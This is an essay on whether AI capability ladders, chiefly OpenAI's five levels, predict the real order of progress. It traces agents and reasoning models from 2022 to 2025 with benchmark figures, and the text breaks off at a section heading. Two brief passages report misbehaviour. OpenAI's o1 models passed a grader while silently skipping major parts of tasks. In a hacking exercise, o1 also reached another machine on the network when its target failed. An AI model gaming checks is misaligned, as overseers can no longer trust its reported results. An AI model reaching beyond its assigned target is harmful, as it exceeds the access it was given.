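# Whether AI capabilities arrive in the order assumed by AGI capability ladders

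## The ladders and the order they assume

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. There is no agreed test for it, so companies and researchers have drawn up scales of progress toward it. A capability ladder is a scale that ranks AI abilities in levels, or rungs, with each expected to follow the one below it. The best-known ladder comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and runs from conversation through reasoning, agency and innovation to the work of whole organizations. Investors, journalists and OpenAI's executives have all used it to say where AI stands and what should come next. Using it to predict what comes next depends on the rungs arriving in the listed order. Whether they do is an empirical question, separate from whether any system deserves the name AGI.

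### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented the scale to employees at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024. Executives said the company was at level 1 and close to level 2, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*, published two days later. The company considered the list a work in progress and said it might adjust the levels after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

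At least three versions of the definitions exist. Bloomberg got one from a company spokesperson. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* printed the terser wording of an internal document. In November 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a third to Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, in the firm's *How To Build The Future*.

| Level | Internal document, in Axios | Spokesperson, in Bloomberg | Altman, to Y Combinator |
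|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The conversational AI of 2024 | Chatbots |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving at the level of a person with a doctorate and no tools | Reasoners, reached with the o1 model |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Several days of actions on a user's behalf | Longer tasks, with many interactions with an environment and requests for human help |
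| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that comes up with new innovations | Like a scientist, explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same | Level 4 at the scale of a whole company |

Several arguments about the order depend on these seemingly small differences. "Aid in invention" is a much lower bar than working like a scientist for months. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI itself is not one of the rungs. He also thought it quite possible that OpenAI would one day skip a level or two.

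The systems on the lower rungs are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold a conversation. Reasoning, in OpenAI's sense, means working longer on a problem before answering it. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital that thinking longer helps with some problems, but that a person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan couldn't work it out even in two years. A language model does this extra work in a chain of thought, which is text that works through intermediate steps before the answer.

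OpenAI improved those chains with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score and shifts toward whatever scored well. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how o1 learned in this way to break problems into smaller steps and correct errors. A language model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Most current agents consist of a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. The loop passes each result back to the model and prompts it for the next action. Developers can build a scaffold around either a plain chatbot or a reasoning model, so they don't have to reach level 2 before building agents. How well such an agent works is a separate question,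 which researchers usually answer with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

At a T-Mobile event in September 2024, a few days after the release of o1, Altman said that the model was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second. He said that this move "took a while", but that the most exciting thing about level 2 was that "it enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*.

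### Google DeepMind's levels and some later ladders

Google DeepMind researchers had published their own ladder, built on a different principle, eight months before the OpenAI meeting. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out "Levels of AGI" that rank systems by how well and how broadly they perform. An Emerging system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

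Each grade applies separately to narrow systems and to general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, counts as a Superhuman narrow system. A general system gets the grade it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 therefore counted as Emerging general systems, because they reached Competent on only a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs.

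The levels that Morris and colleagues define are not tied to particular abilities. A system could climb them by improving first at mathematics and later at long tasks, or in the reverse order, so Morris and colleagues make no claim that reasoning precedes agency. They did think the order of particular skills mattered for safety, and gave the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

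Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, with six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. More capable AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to allow, and they may prefer less than the maximum. The paper also gives a rough forecast of the capability needed for each level, and it places scientific discovery and agents in the opposite order from OpenAI's ladder. Using AI to advance scientific discovery, as with protein folding, is at autonomy level 4. The full agent is at level 5, which Morris and colleagues expected only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "agent". The level 5 agent acts safely without continuous human oversight and consults people when necessary, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's several days of work for a user.

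One criticism of the scheme comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* divides agency into four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They apply these to systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car and a language model with tools. On their account, an AI system has a profile across these dimensions, so a single rung marked "agents" would group very different systems together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to the two-way split between narrow and general systems and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

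Testing is another weak point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the DeepMind levels only partial credit for testability, because Morris and colleagues set out requirements for a future benchmark but don't supply one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill that gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Other ladders also rank kinds of ability, as OpenAI's does, but in different orders. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places language-model agents on the first rung above fixed office automation, with self-improving AI next, and has no separate rung for reasoning. To reach the agent rung, a system need only succeed on half of a set of bounded tasks and handle three tools tolerably well. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) bases its ranking on how agents failed in realistic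 work environments. From bottom to top, it lists tool use, planning, adaptability, staying anchored to the facts of the situation, and common-sense reasoning, but it describes development as "not strictly linear", with abilities that overlap and evolve in parallel.

I would not read too much into any one of these reversals, because the ladders define "reasoning" differently. In one it means solving doctoral-level problems, and in another it means making sensible guesses about an ambiguous request.

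 They do show how much the order depends on where each author sets the bar for a rung.

### Three readings of the order

OpenAI's list leaves open why the rungs should come in that sequence, and Altman's remarks support three different answers.

On the prerequisite reading, each rung provides something the next one requires. There should then be no agents that cannot reason or innovators that cannot act, and one clear case of either would refute the claim. In its strict form, this reading makes the ladder a cumulative scale, on which any system that passes a rung also passes every rung below it. Altman's word "enables" only partly supports this reading, because reasoning could speed up the arrival of agents even if they could also have been developed another way.

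The order might instead be an empirical regularity, meaning that abilities tend to arrive in this sequence but don't have to. Altman came close to this view when he told Tan that the levels were "our best guess roughly of the order of things". One exception would weaken the regularity without refuting it, so the number and size of the exceptions matter.

The list may instead be a development plan, a statement of what one company meant to build and when. In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI now basically knew what to do and that its research path was fairly clear. In January 2025 he predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (Fortune, 2025). Such a plan is partly self-fulfilling, because a company that puts its best researchers on reasoning will probably get reasoning first. That result is weak evidence of what another company would have found with other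 priorities.

The readings can be true together, since a company may plan in a certain order because it believes the earlier levels are prerequisites for the later ones. But if agency is a prerequisite for innovation, the absence of dependable agents is good evidence that AI innovators are some way off, whereas if the order is only OpenAI's plan, their absence is hardly evidence of that.

### The case for prerequisites, step by step

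The case for the assumed order is strongest for the step from conversation to reasoning. A chain of thought is written in language, so a model that cannot handle language cannot write out its intermediate steps. This argument applies only to language models. AlphaGo plays Go better than nearly all skilled humans but cannot hold a conversation, so the claim that conversation comes before reasoning has to be about general problem-solving.

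The best argument for placing reasoning before agency is arithmetic. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. With 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. With 1,000 steps, the first agent finishes almost none and the second finishes about 37%.

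Better reasoning raises *p* and lets the agent notice and repair its mistakes, so one error no longer ruins the whole task. This makes Altman's expectation of a quick move to level 3 reasonable. But an agent may not need to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, since a much weaker reasoner might be good enough for tasks that are short or tolerate some errors.

Whether innovation requires agency depends on the definition. Altman's innovator explores something poorly understood over a long period, so his definition requires a system that can pursue a goal for that long. The internal document's definition is "AI that can aid in invention", which a system with almost no agency could meet by answering a scientist's questions well.

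Altman himself had begun to doubt this step by November 2024. He had expected the move from level 2 to level 3 to be quick and the move from level 3 to level 4 to be much harder and to require "medium-sized or larger new ideas". Then a startup called Camfer came third in a hackathon that Y Combinator held for o1. Its entry repeatedly revised an airfoil design that would not fly until it had a competitive amount of lift. Tan said that this sounded like level 4. Altman replied that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" from existing models by using them creatively. The entry resembled level 4 work at a time when OpenAI placed itself on level 2, though one hackathon entry is thin evidence of invention and Camfer had already built much of the underlying design software.

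Altman described level 5, the last level, as doing "that", apparently the innovator's work, at the scale of a company, so his description also makes the level below a requirement. The plainer wording, AI that can do the work of an organization, doesn't include that requirement. Tan remarked that several agents correcting one another already resembled a very small organization. On that view, a modest version of level 5 needs only level 3.

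### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, criticized OpenAI's sequence in July 2024, soon after it was reported. He argued that OpenAI had listed distinct applications or outcomes and had no good grounds for calling them levels. As evidence, he pointed to the many human agents who act competently on other people's behalf but could not solve doctorate-level problems. Grocery stores, taxi companies and manufacturing plants run well without employing anyone with a PhD.

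Manheim argued that OpenAI's next model might combine abilities in ways the ladder excludes. It could be an organization that cannot innovate (level 5 without level 4), an innovator that cannot work independently for several days (level 4 without level 3), or an agent without doctoral skills (level 3 without level 2). He allowed that a fuller account from OpenAI might resolve his objection, but he suspected that the levels served mainly to market the idea that the company's systems would develop predictably.

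Against the claim that the higher rungs logically require the lower ones, this seems to me decisive.

This argument is weaker against a claim about engineering. A shop assistant without a doctorate still has common sense, remembers what has happened that day and notices when something has gone wrong, and the language models of 2024 had these abilities only in part. Training in reasoning might be the practical way to give them to a machine, even though people acquire them without it. Manheim granted something close to this when he wrote that the agents of the time failed partly because of the limits of their underlying models and partly because they lacked better structures around them. Only the dates when the capabilities arrive can settle the engineering claim.

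### Three dates of arrival

A capability can have three different arrival dates, depending on how arrival is defined. It is first demonstrated when someone shows a system doing the task, perhaps only once and on a favorable example. It is reliable when a system succeeds at a stated rate on tasks that its developers did not pick for the test. It is widely used when many people or firms depend on it for ordinary work.

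Morris and colleagues argue that the definition of AGI should not require deployment. A system that could replace a worker has that capability whether or not anyone deploys it, and deployment brings in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to capability. But they do insist on reliability, so a language model that writes code or does mathematics without being dependably correct does not yet perform well enough, however wide its range.

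Even a product already on sale can perform worse in ordinary use than in tests. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, Expert in principle because it drew better than most people can, but suggested it might be only Competent in practice. Most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images, and skilled prompt writers were selling theirs.

The gap between an ability's first demonstration and the date it becomes dependable enough to be useful differs from one ability to another, so the choice of date can reverse their order. Suppose that developers first demonstrate agents in one year and an AI discovery the year after. An AI system needs to succeed only once to make a discovery, because people can keep using a new proof or a faster algorithm once someone has checked it, however many earlier attempts failed. An agent with access to a company's files has to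 be right nearly every time, which may take years to achieve. Agents would then come before innovators by date of first demonstration, but innovators may come first by the date each became dependable enough to be useful.

Comparing the first demonstration of one level with the practical use of another causes a different error. Altman counted level 2 as reached with the release of o1, which is close to a first demonstration. His January 2025 forecast for agents was about joining the workforce, which is closer to use. Anyone who compares those two statements will place reasoning well ahead of agency, even if working agents had appeared in laboratories before o1.

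## Agents before and after o1, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on September 12, 2024. By then researchers had been building agents on ordinary language models for about two years. If agency depends on the kind of reasoning that o1 introduced, those earlier agents should have failed, and an agent built on o1 should have been much better.

### ReAct and Auto-GPT

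In October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a loop that most later agents use in some form. The model writes a thought, such as a plan or a guess about where to look, and then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns an observation, and the model writes its next thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and only adds text that the model can use to choose its next action.

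Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model that was not a chatbot, a few worked examples and let it continue in the same style, without training it for the task. One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. A game can take an expert more than 50 steps. PaLM won 71% of 134 unfamiliar games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. With the thoughts removed from the examples, its best result was 45%. Another test was WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent had to buy an item that met all of a customer's requirements. It succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 30% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

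On these figures, a few lines of untrained reasoning already made a language model a better agent, but that explanation may be wrong. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problems, and finds that mixing thoughts with actions contributed nothing. Even minor changes, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results.

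The ReAct agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a fault that kept turning up in later systems. Yao and colleagues counted this as a reasoning error, a category that covered 47% of the failures they examined on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

Auto-GPT made the fault widely known. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published the program at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and GPT-4 split it into subtasks, searched the web, wrote files and criticized its own progress in a loop that could run without further human input. Many people who tried it saw it drift from the goal or repeat the same search, adding to their charges.

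Its loop was much like ReAct's, but its goals were far more open-ended. GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the results of earlier steps became unavailable unless the program retrieved them from a separate memory. A goal like growing a business also provides no external signal that a subtask is finished or that an early step was a mistake, so the agent had to rely on GPT-4 to evaluate its own work, which it did poorly.

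### SWE-bench and SWE-agent

Agents are much easier to build and measure in software, because programmers already write tests that show whether their code works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used such tests to grade AI systems on 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or feature request that a human programmer has since resolved. The system receives the issue's text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

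The benchmark then runs the project's tests on the patched code. At least one of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. A median of 51 other tests check that existing features still work. A patch counts only if all the tests pass. The human solutions changed an average of 33 lines, so a large part of the difficulty is finding the right lines to change.

Claude 2, a chat model from Anthropic, got the best of the first scores, resolving only 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a patch without being able to look further or run anything, so it wasn't acting as an agent.

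In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a scaffold with commands for searching the code, viewing about 100 lines of a file at a time, editing those lines and running programs. With this scaffold, the model resolved 12.47% of the issues, compared with 1.31% when it had to write a patch from the retrieved files alone.

The design of the commands also affected performance. On a subset of 300 tasks, an agent with only the standard Linux command line resolved 11%, while the full SWE-agent resolved 18%. Removing SWE-agent's checker, which rejected edits containing syntax errors, lowered its score to 15%.

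This more than ninefold improvement came with no change to the model, so much of what separated a chatbot from an agent in early 2024 was ordinary software. SWE-agent had demonstrated the ability to resolve issues, but it still failed on seven out of eight and was far from dependable.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Better chat models closed a good part of the remaining gap. Most scores from this period are on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for solvability. It is easier than the full benchmark, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists dated submissions in which SWE-agent scored 22.4% on Verified with GPT-4 in April 2024 and 33.6% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

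On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. It scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the June version in Anthropic's own scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), this was higher than the score of any other publicly available model, including o1-preview.

Anthropic used a simple scaffold that gave the model a command line and a file editor and let it decide when it had finished. In a typical run, the model wrote a script to reproduce the bug, changed the code, ran the script again and submitted its patch after 12 steps, though many successful runs took hundreds of turns. Older models tended to repeat their mistakes, a fault that plagued ReAct and Auto-GPT. The upgraded model partly overcame this by correcting itself more often and trying several solutions.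 Neubig and Wang, in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, soon reached 53% with the same model in a different scaffold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also operate a computer by reading screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The OSWorld benchmark tests this skill with everyday tasks in desktop and web applications and checks the outcome with a script. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the model completed 14.9% of tasks when it had 15 steps per task and 22% when it had 50. People complete about 72%. The model had trouble scrolling and dragging, and Anthropic described the feature as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". In simulated customer service, the model resolved 69.2% of retail cases and 46.0% of airline cases.

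None of this required a reasoning model's long deliberation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 16.0% of the problems on the AIME, a competition for strong US high school mathematicians.

### What o1 added

Language models could already reason a little when prompted to. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled a problem he gave GPT-3 in 2021. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes and then 17 more, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms. When Parascandolo told it to think first, it worked through the two batches and reached the correct answer, 322 kilograms.

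Such prompting worked only some of the time, and it gave researchers little control over how the model reasoned. They couldn't easily train the model on examples of reasoning either, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to let the model develop its own way of reasoning. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Hunter Lightman, another OpenAI researcher, said that when the model got stuck on a mathematics problem, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach. He had doubted that a system built to predict the next word would ever do that.

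o1 did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model, on exam questions. According to OpenAI, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 77.3% to GPT-4o's 50.6% and beat the experts with doctorates OpenAI recruited for comparison.

o1 was behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at fixing software, although it should also have been far ahead there if reasoning at this level were the main thing agents lacked.

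| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 16.0% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

The software scores come from different scaffolds, which makes the comparison unfair to o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) explains that o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. OpenAI therefore used Agentless, a scaffold that takes a model through a fixed series of stages and doesn't let it choose its own actions. The resulting scores measure how well o1 writes patches but are weak evidence of how well it acts. The two o1 models did share a scaffold, however, and the one that scored 30 points higher in mathematics scored no higher in software.

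Other early tests also gave mixed results. OpenAI gave the o1 models longer tasks, such as setting up a server that runs a particular language model. Some attempts passed the automatic grader, but people who read them found that the models had silently skipped major parts, in several cases by loading an easier model than the one requested. OpenAI did not count these tasks as passed. On MLE-bench, a set of data science competitions, the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 6 percentage points.

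OpenAI's earlier *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes a few errands that a laboratory assistant might do on a computer. OpenAI judged GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model from 2023, the most capable at them, with o1-preview second. In ten attempts to order DNA through a web browser, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded every time and o1-preview once. With a different scaffold, o1-preview found and downloaded a published genome in all ten attempts, while GPT-4 Turbo, using the browser, did so twice. These tests are too small to rank the models, but they don't suggest a large gain in agency. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, also found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, though it could not rule out that they were capable of more.

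A hacking exercise reported by Axios hinted at what reasoning might contribute. The program that o1 was supposed to attack had stopped running, so the model scanned the network and found the information it needed on another machine. An Auto-GPT agent would probably have kept trying to attack the original program.

The most likely explanation for o1's modest start is that OpenAI had trained it to think but not to use tools. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is consistent with this. Both ran in the SWE-agent scaffold on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. V3, a chat model, resolved 24%, while R1, a reasoning model developed from an earlier version of V3, resolved none. The leaderboard doesn't explain R1's score, but R1 was strong at reasoning, so it probably failed because of how it handled the scaffold.

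### How far better steps make better agents

The case for expecting more from reasoning rests on the formula *pⁿ*, which gives an agent's chance of finishing a task of *n* steps if it has a chance *p* of getting each step right. At 99% per step, an agent finishes about 37% of its 100-step tasks.

The formula also gives the length of task that an agent can finish half the time, roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps. A per-step success rate of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long. An improvement in reasoning that barely changes scores on single questions could therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks.

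This assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors. A step then ruins the task with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of finishing becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time (*p*) and catches 90% of its errors (*r*) finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and catches none.

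An agent can correct a mistake if the model notices it unaided, as in the backtracking that Lightman noticed, or if its environment reveals it. Even a weak reasoner can learn from a failing test or a rejected edit that something has gone wrong. This helps explain why chat models became useful at software before they could reliably operate a screen, where a click in the wrong place may produce no warning. It also explains how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could succeed after hundreds of turns. Without correction, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 300 steps in only 5% of attempts. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email or deleting a file that had no copy.

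The formula also treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. Yang and colleagues found that in the SWE-agent runs with GPT-4 Turbo, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, which dropped to 57.2% after one failed edit. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and unsuccessful ones an average of 21. The formula may explain part of that difference, since more steps bring more chances to fail, but an agent that has already gone wrong also tends to keep going.

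*p* also varies between tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It averages 99% per step, but it finishes about 57% of 100-step tasks, while the formula gives 37% for a uniform 99%. Such an agent would be useful for the easy half of its tasks long before anyone could trust it with all of them.

The remaining argument is too weak to support the ladder's order. Agents improve when they make fewer errors or correct more of them. Training a model to reason can do both, but so can better tools, clearer feedback or a stronger chat model.

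### The agent products of 2025

The companies soon combined these approaches. Four of the best-known agents went on sale or into public trials within five months.

| Product | First release | What it does | Model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | Uses websites through a browser | GPT-4o's vision combined with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Searches the web and writes reports with citations | A version of o3, the reasoning model that followed o1 |
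| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Edits and runs code from a command line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer at once or reason at length |
| Codex (OpenAI) | May 2025 | Works on software tasks in the cloud | A version of o3 trained further for software engineering |

All four relied on models with some training in reasoning. Operator came out four months after o1-preview, which fits Altman's prediction that level 2 would lead to level 3 quickly. Anthropic, however, had offered computer use to developers in October 2024 without a reasoning model.

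These dates can't show how much reasoning contributed, since the companies were also training their models to use tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* provides better evidence because it tested many 2025 models on the same 50 software tasks in the same scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 54% of the tasks with reasoning set to high and 50% without that setting, while the later Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 54% either way. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly worse at high effort than at low. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sold as a model without extended reasoning, resolved 44%, compared with 46% for o3 at medium effort.

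One task is worth two points here, so all of these gaps could be chance, but longer thinking during the task made no large difference. The Claude results don't rule out a benefit from training in reasoning, because both settings use the same trained model. GPT-4.1 is better evidence on that point, since it came within one task of o3. But errors are easiest to catch in software with tests, and reasoning may matter more in work that gives less feedback.

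### Which came first

ReAct, SWE-agent and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet all came out before o1-preview, so they are exceptions to the assumed order in which reasoning models precede agents. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet is often the first example people give to argue that agents didn't need reasoning models, but it doesn't show that agents came earlier, because Anthropic released it almost six weeks after o1-preview.

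The result is still strong evidence against the claim that a capable agent requires a reasoning model. A model without extended reasoning, using two general-purpose tools, beat the previous best score on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which Anthropic reported at the time as 45.2%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reason to some extent. It wrote out thoughts between actions, and its 65.0% on GPQA Diamond was closer to o1's score than to GPT-4o's. A defender of the ladder could fairly cite this as evidence that agents need some ability to reason. But chat models already had that ability, and OpenAI counted them as level 1.

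Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to train the model, but it did not publish enough detail to tell. If it did, the model would have shared part of o1's training method. Even then, an agent that led on software tasks but failed five out of six problems on a high school mathematics exam is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence.

The strongest defense of the ladder's order relies on a strict definition of level 3. OpenAI's spokesperson had described agents that act for a user over several days, and nothing available in 2024 came close to that. By that definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not skip level 2, because it never reached level 3. If level 3 only requires systems that can take actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did reach it without passing level 2, but so did PaLM with a ReAct prompt.

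Agents were first demonstrated almost two years before reasoning models. Whether they also became reliable first depends on the success rate required. If resolving half of a set of checked software issues is enough, agents built on a chat model reached that rate in late 2024, shortly after o1-preview was released. Success rates for computer use were still far below that, and most of the agents that companies sold in 2025 for longer or more varied work used reasoning models.

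Even that later progress began before o1. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimates that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

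## Models trained to reason and use tools together

OpenAI's ladder puts reasoning and agency on separate rungs, with reasoning arriving first. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, comes close to having reasoning without agency. DeepSeek trained it to reason at length without tools, and it failed all 50 software tasks in the comparison with the chat model V3. Three months after R1, OpenAI released o3, which it had trained to use tools while reasoning. If one training process can produce both abilities, they may not belong on separate rungs.

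Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company already wanted tools inside the chain of thought when it was training o1. They were difficult to implement and took another six months. McGrew also recalled that OpenAI's 2020 plans led toward a model that could use a computer, and that its work on reasoning really started in 2021. The gap between o1 and o3 therefore reflects engineering time more than any need to finish level 2 before starting level 3.

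### How the training works

R1 learned from verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can compute, such as whether a final answer is correct. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a version of this training in which the model reasons and then answers without using tools. Any fact or calculation the model needs has to come from its own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

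OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o3, but two open experiments show how developers can add tools to this process. Jin and colleagues gave their models a search engine. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, gave theirs an interpreter that runs code. An attempt at a mathematics problem in ReTool goes like this:

1. The model receives the problem and starts reasoning in ordinary text.
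2. If a calculation would help, it writes a block of code. When it closes the block, the training software pauses it.
3. The software runs the code and adds the output, or the error message, to the text.
4. The model continues from there. It can reason further, fix its code, write new code or give a final answer.
5. A program compares the answer with the correct one and scores the whole attempt: 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

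The record of an attempt, called a trajectory, mixes thoughts, actions and observations as ReAct's loop does. ReAct prompted a model to behave this way, whereas here training uses the attempt's score to change the model itself.

To turn scores into changes, the training algorithm compares each attempt with a baseline. One common choice is the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so a successful attempt is 1.5 above it and a failed one 0.5 below. This difference is the advantage, *A*. In simplified form, the algorithm then moves the model's parameters in the direction

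*A* × Σ *I*ₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is one token (a word or part of a word) in the trajectory, and π(*y*ₜ) is the probability the model gave it, given everything before it. ∇ stands for the direction that would raise this probability. *I*ₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the tool. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt succeeded and less likely if it failed.

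This formula treats reasoning and acting the same way. A thought such as "it would be easier to count these by computer", the code that follows and the interpretation of the output are all rewarded according to the same final score. The method is crude, because a pointless search in a successful attempt also gets credit. Over many attempts, pointless steps appear about as often in failures, so most of that credit cancels out. Feng and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each token, but these estimates are still based on the final score.

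Leaving out the tool's own text keeps the algorithm from training the model on passages it didn't write. Jin and colleagues found that their best model answered 43.1% of questions correctly when this text was left out and 34.3% when it was included.

### Training with and without tools

Feng and colleagues started from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. They trained one version with the interpreter and another on text alone, giving each some worked examples before reinforcement learning. They ran each version 32 times on the AIME problems and averaged the results.

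| Training | Interpreter available in the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples, then reinforcement learning on text | No | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Tool examples only | Yes | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Tool examples, then reinforcement learning with tools | Yes | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The version trained with tools got its result after 400 training steps, compared with 1,080 for the text version. But it also had the interpreter during the test, so its 27-point lead on the 2024 problems reflects both better training and access to the interpreter. The version in the middle row had the interpreter too but no reinforcement learning, so the 26 points by which it trails the tool-trained version on the same problems must come from that missing training.

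By the end of reinforcement learning, the model used code on nearly 98% of the problems, and its programs were almost five times as long as at the start. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because short programs replaced long calculations written out in text. It also began to correct its own code after error messages, although the reward did not depend on whether the code ran.

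Jin and colleagues got a similar result in the search experiment, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions from two collections and tested it on questions from seven. When trained to search while reasoning, the model gave the exact expected answer 43.1% of the time. With R1-style training on the same questions but no search engine, it scored 27.6%. Access to search can't explain the whole improvement, because a Qwen model of the same size that was only prompted to search while reasoning scored 20.6%.

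A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained less, with its average rising from 22.9% to 30.3%. On one set of questions that require several facts, the version that searched did much worse than the version that didn't, scoring 8.8% against 22.4%. A model may need some ability before learning to use tools helps much, which would be a modest prerequisite of the kind the ladder assumes.

The two comparisons show that joint training makes a model better at solving problems with tools. Neither tested the tool-trained model without its tool, so they don't show whether it also became better at reasoning unaided.

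### Whether one skill improves the other

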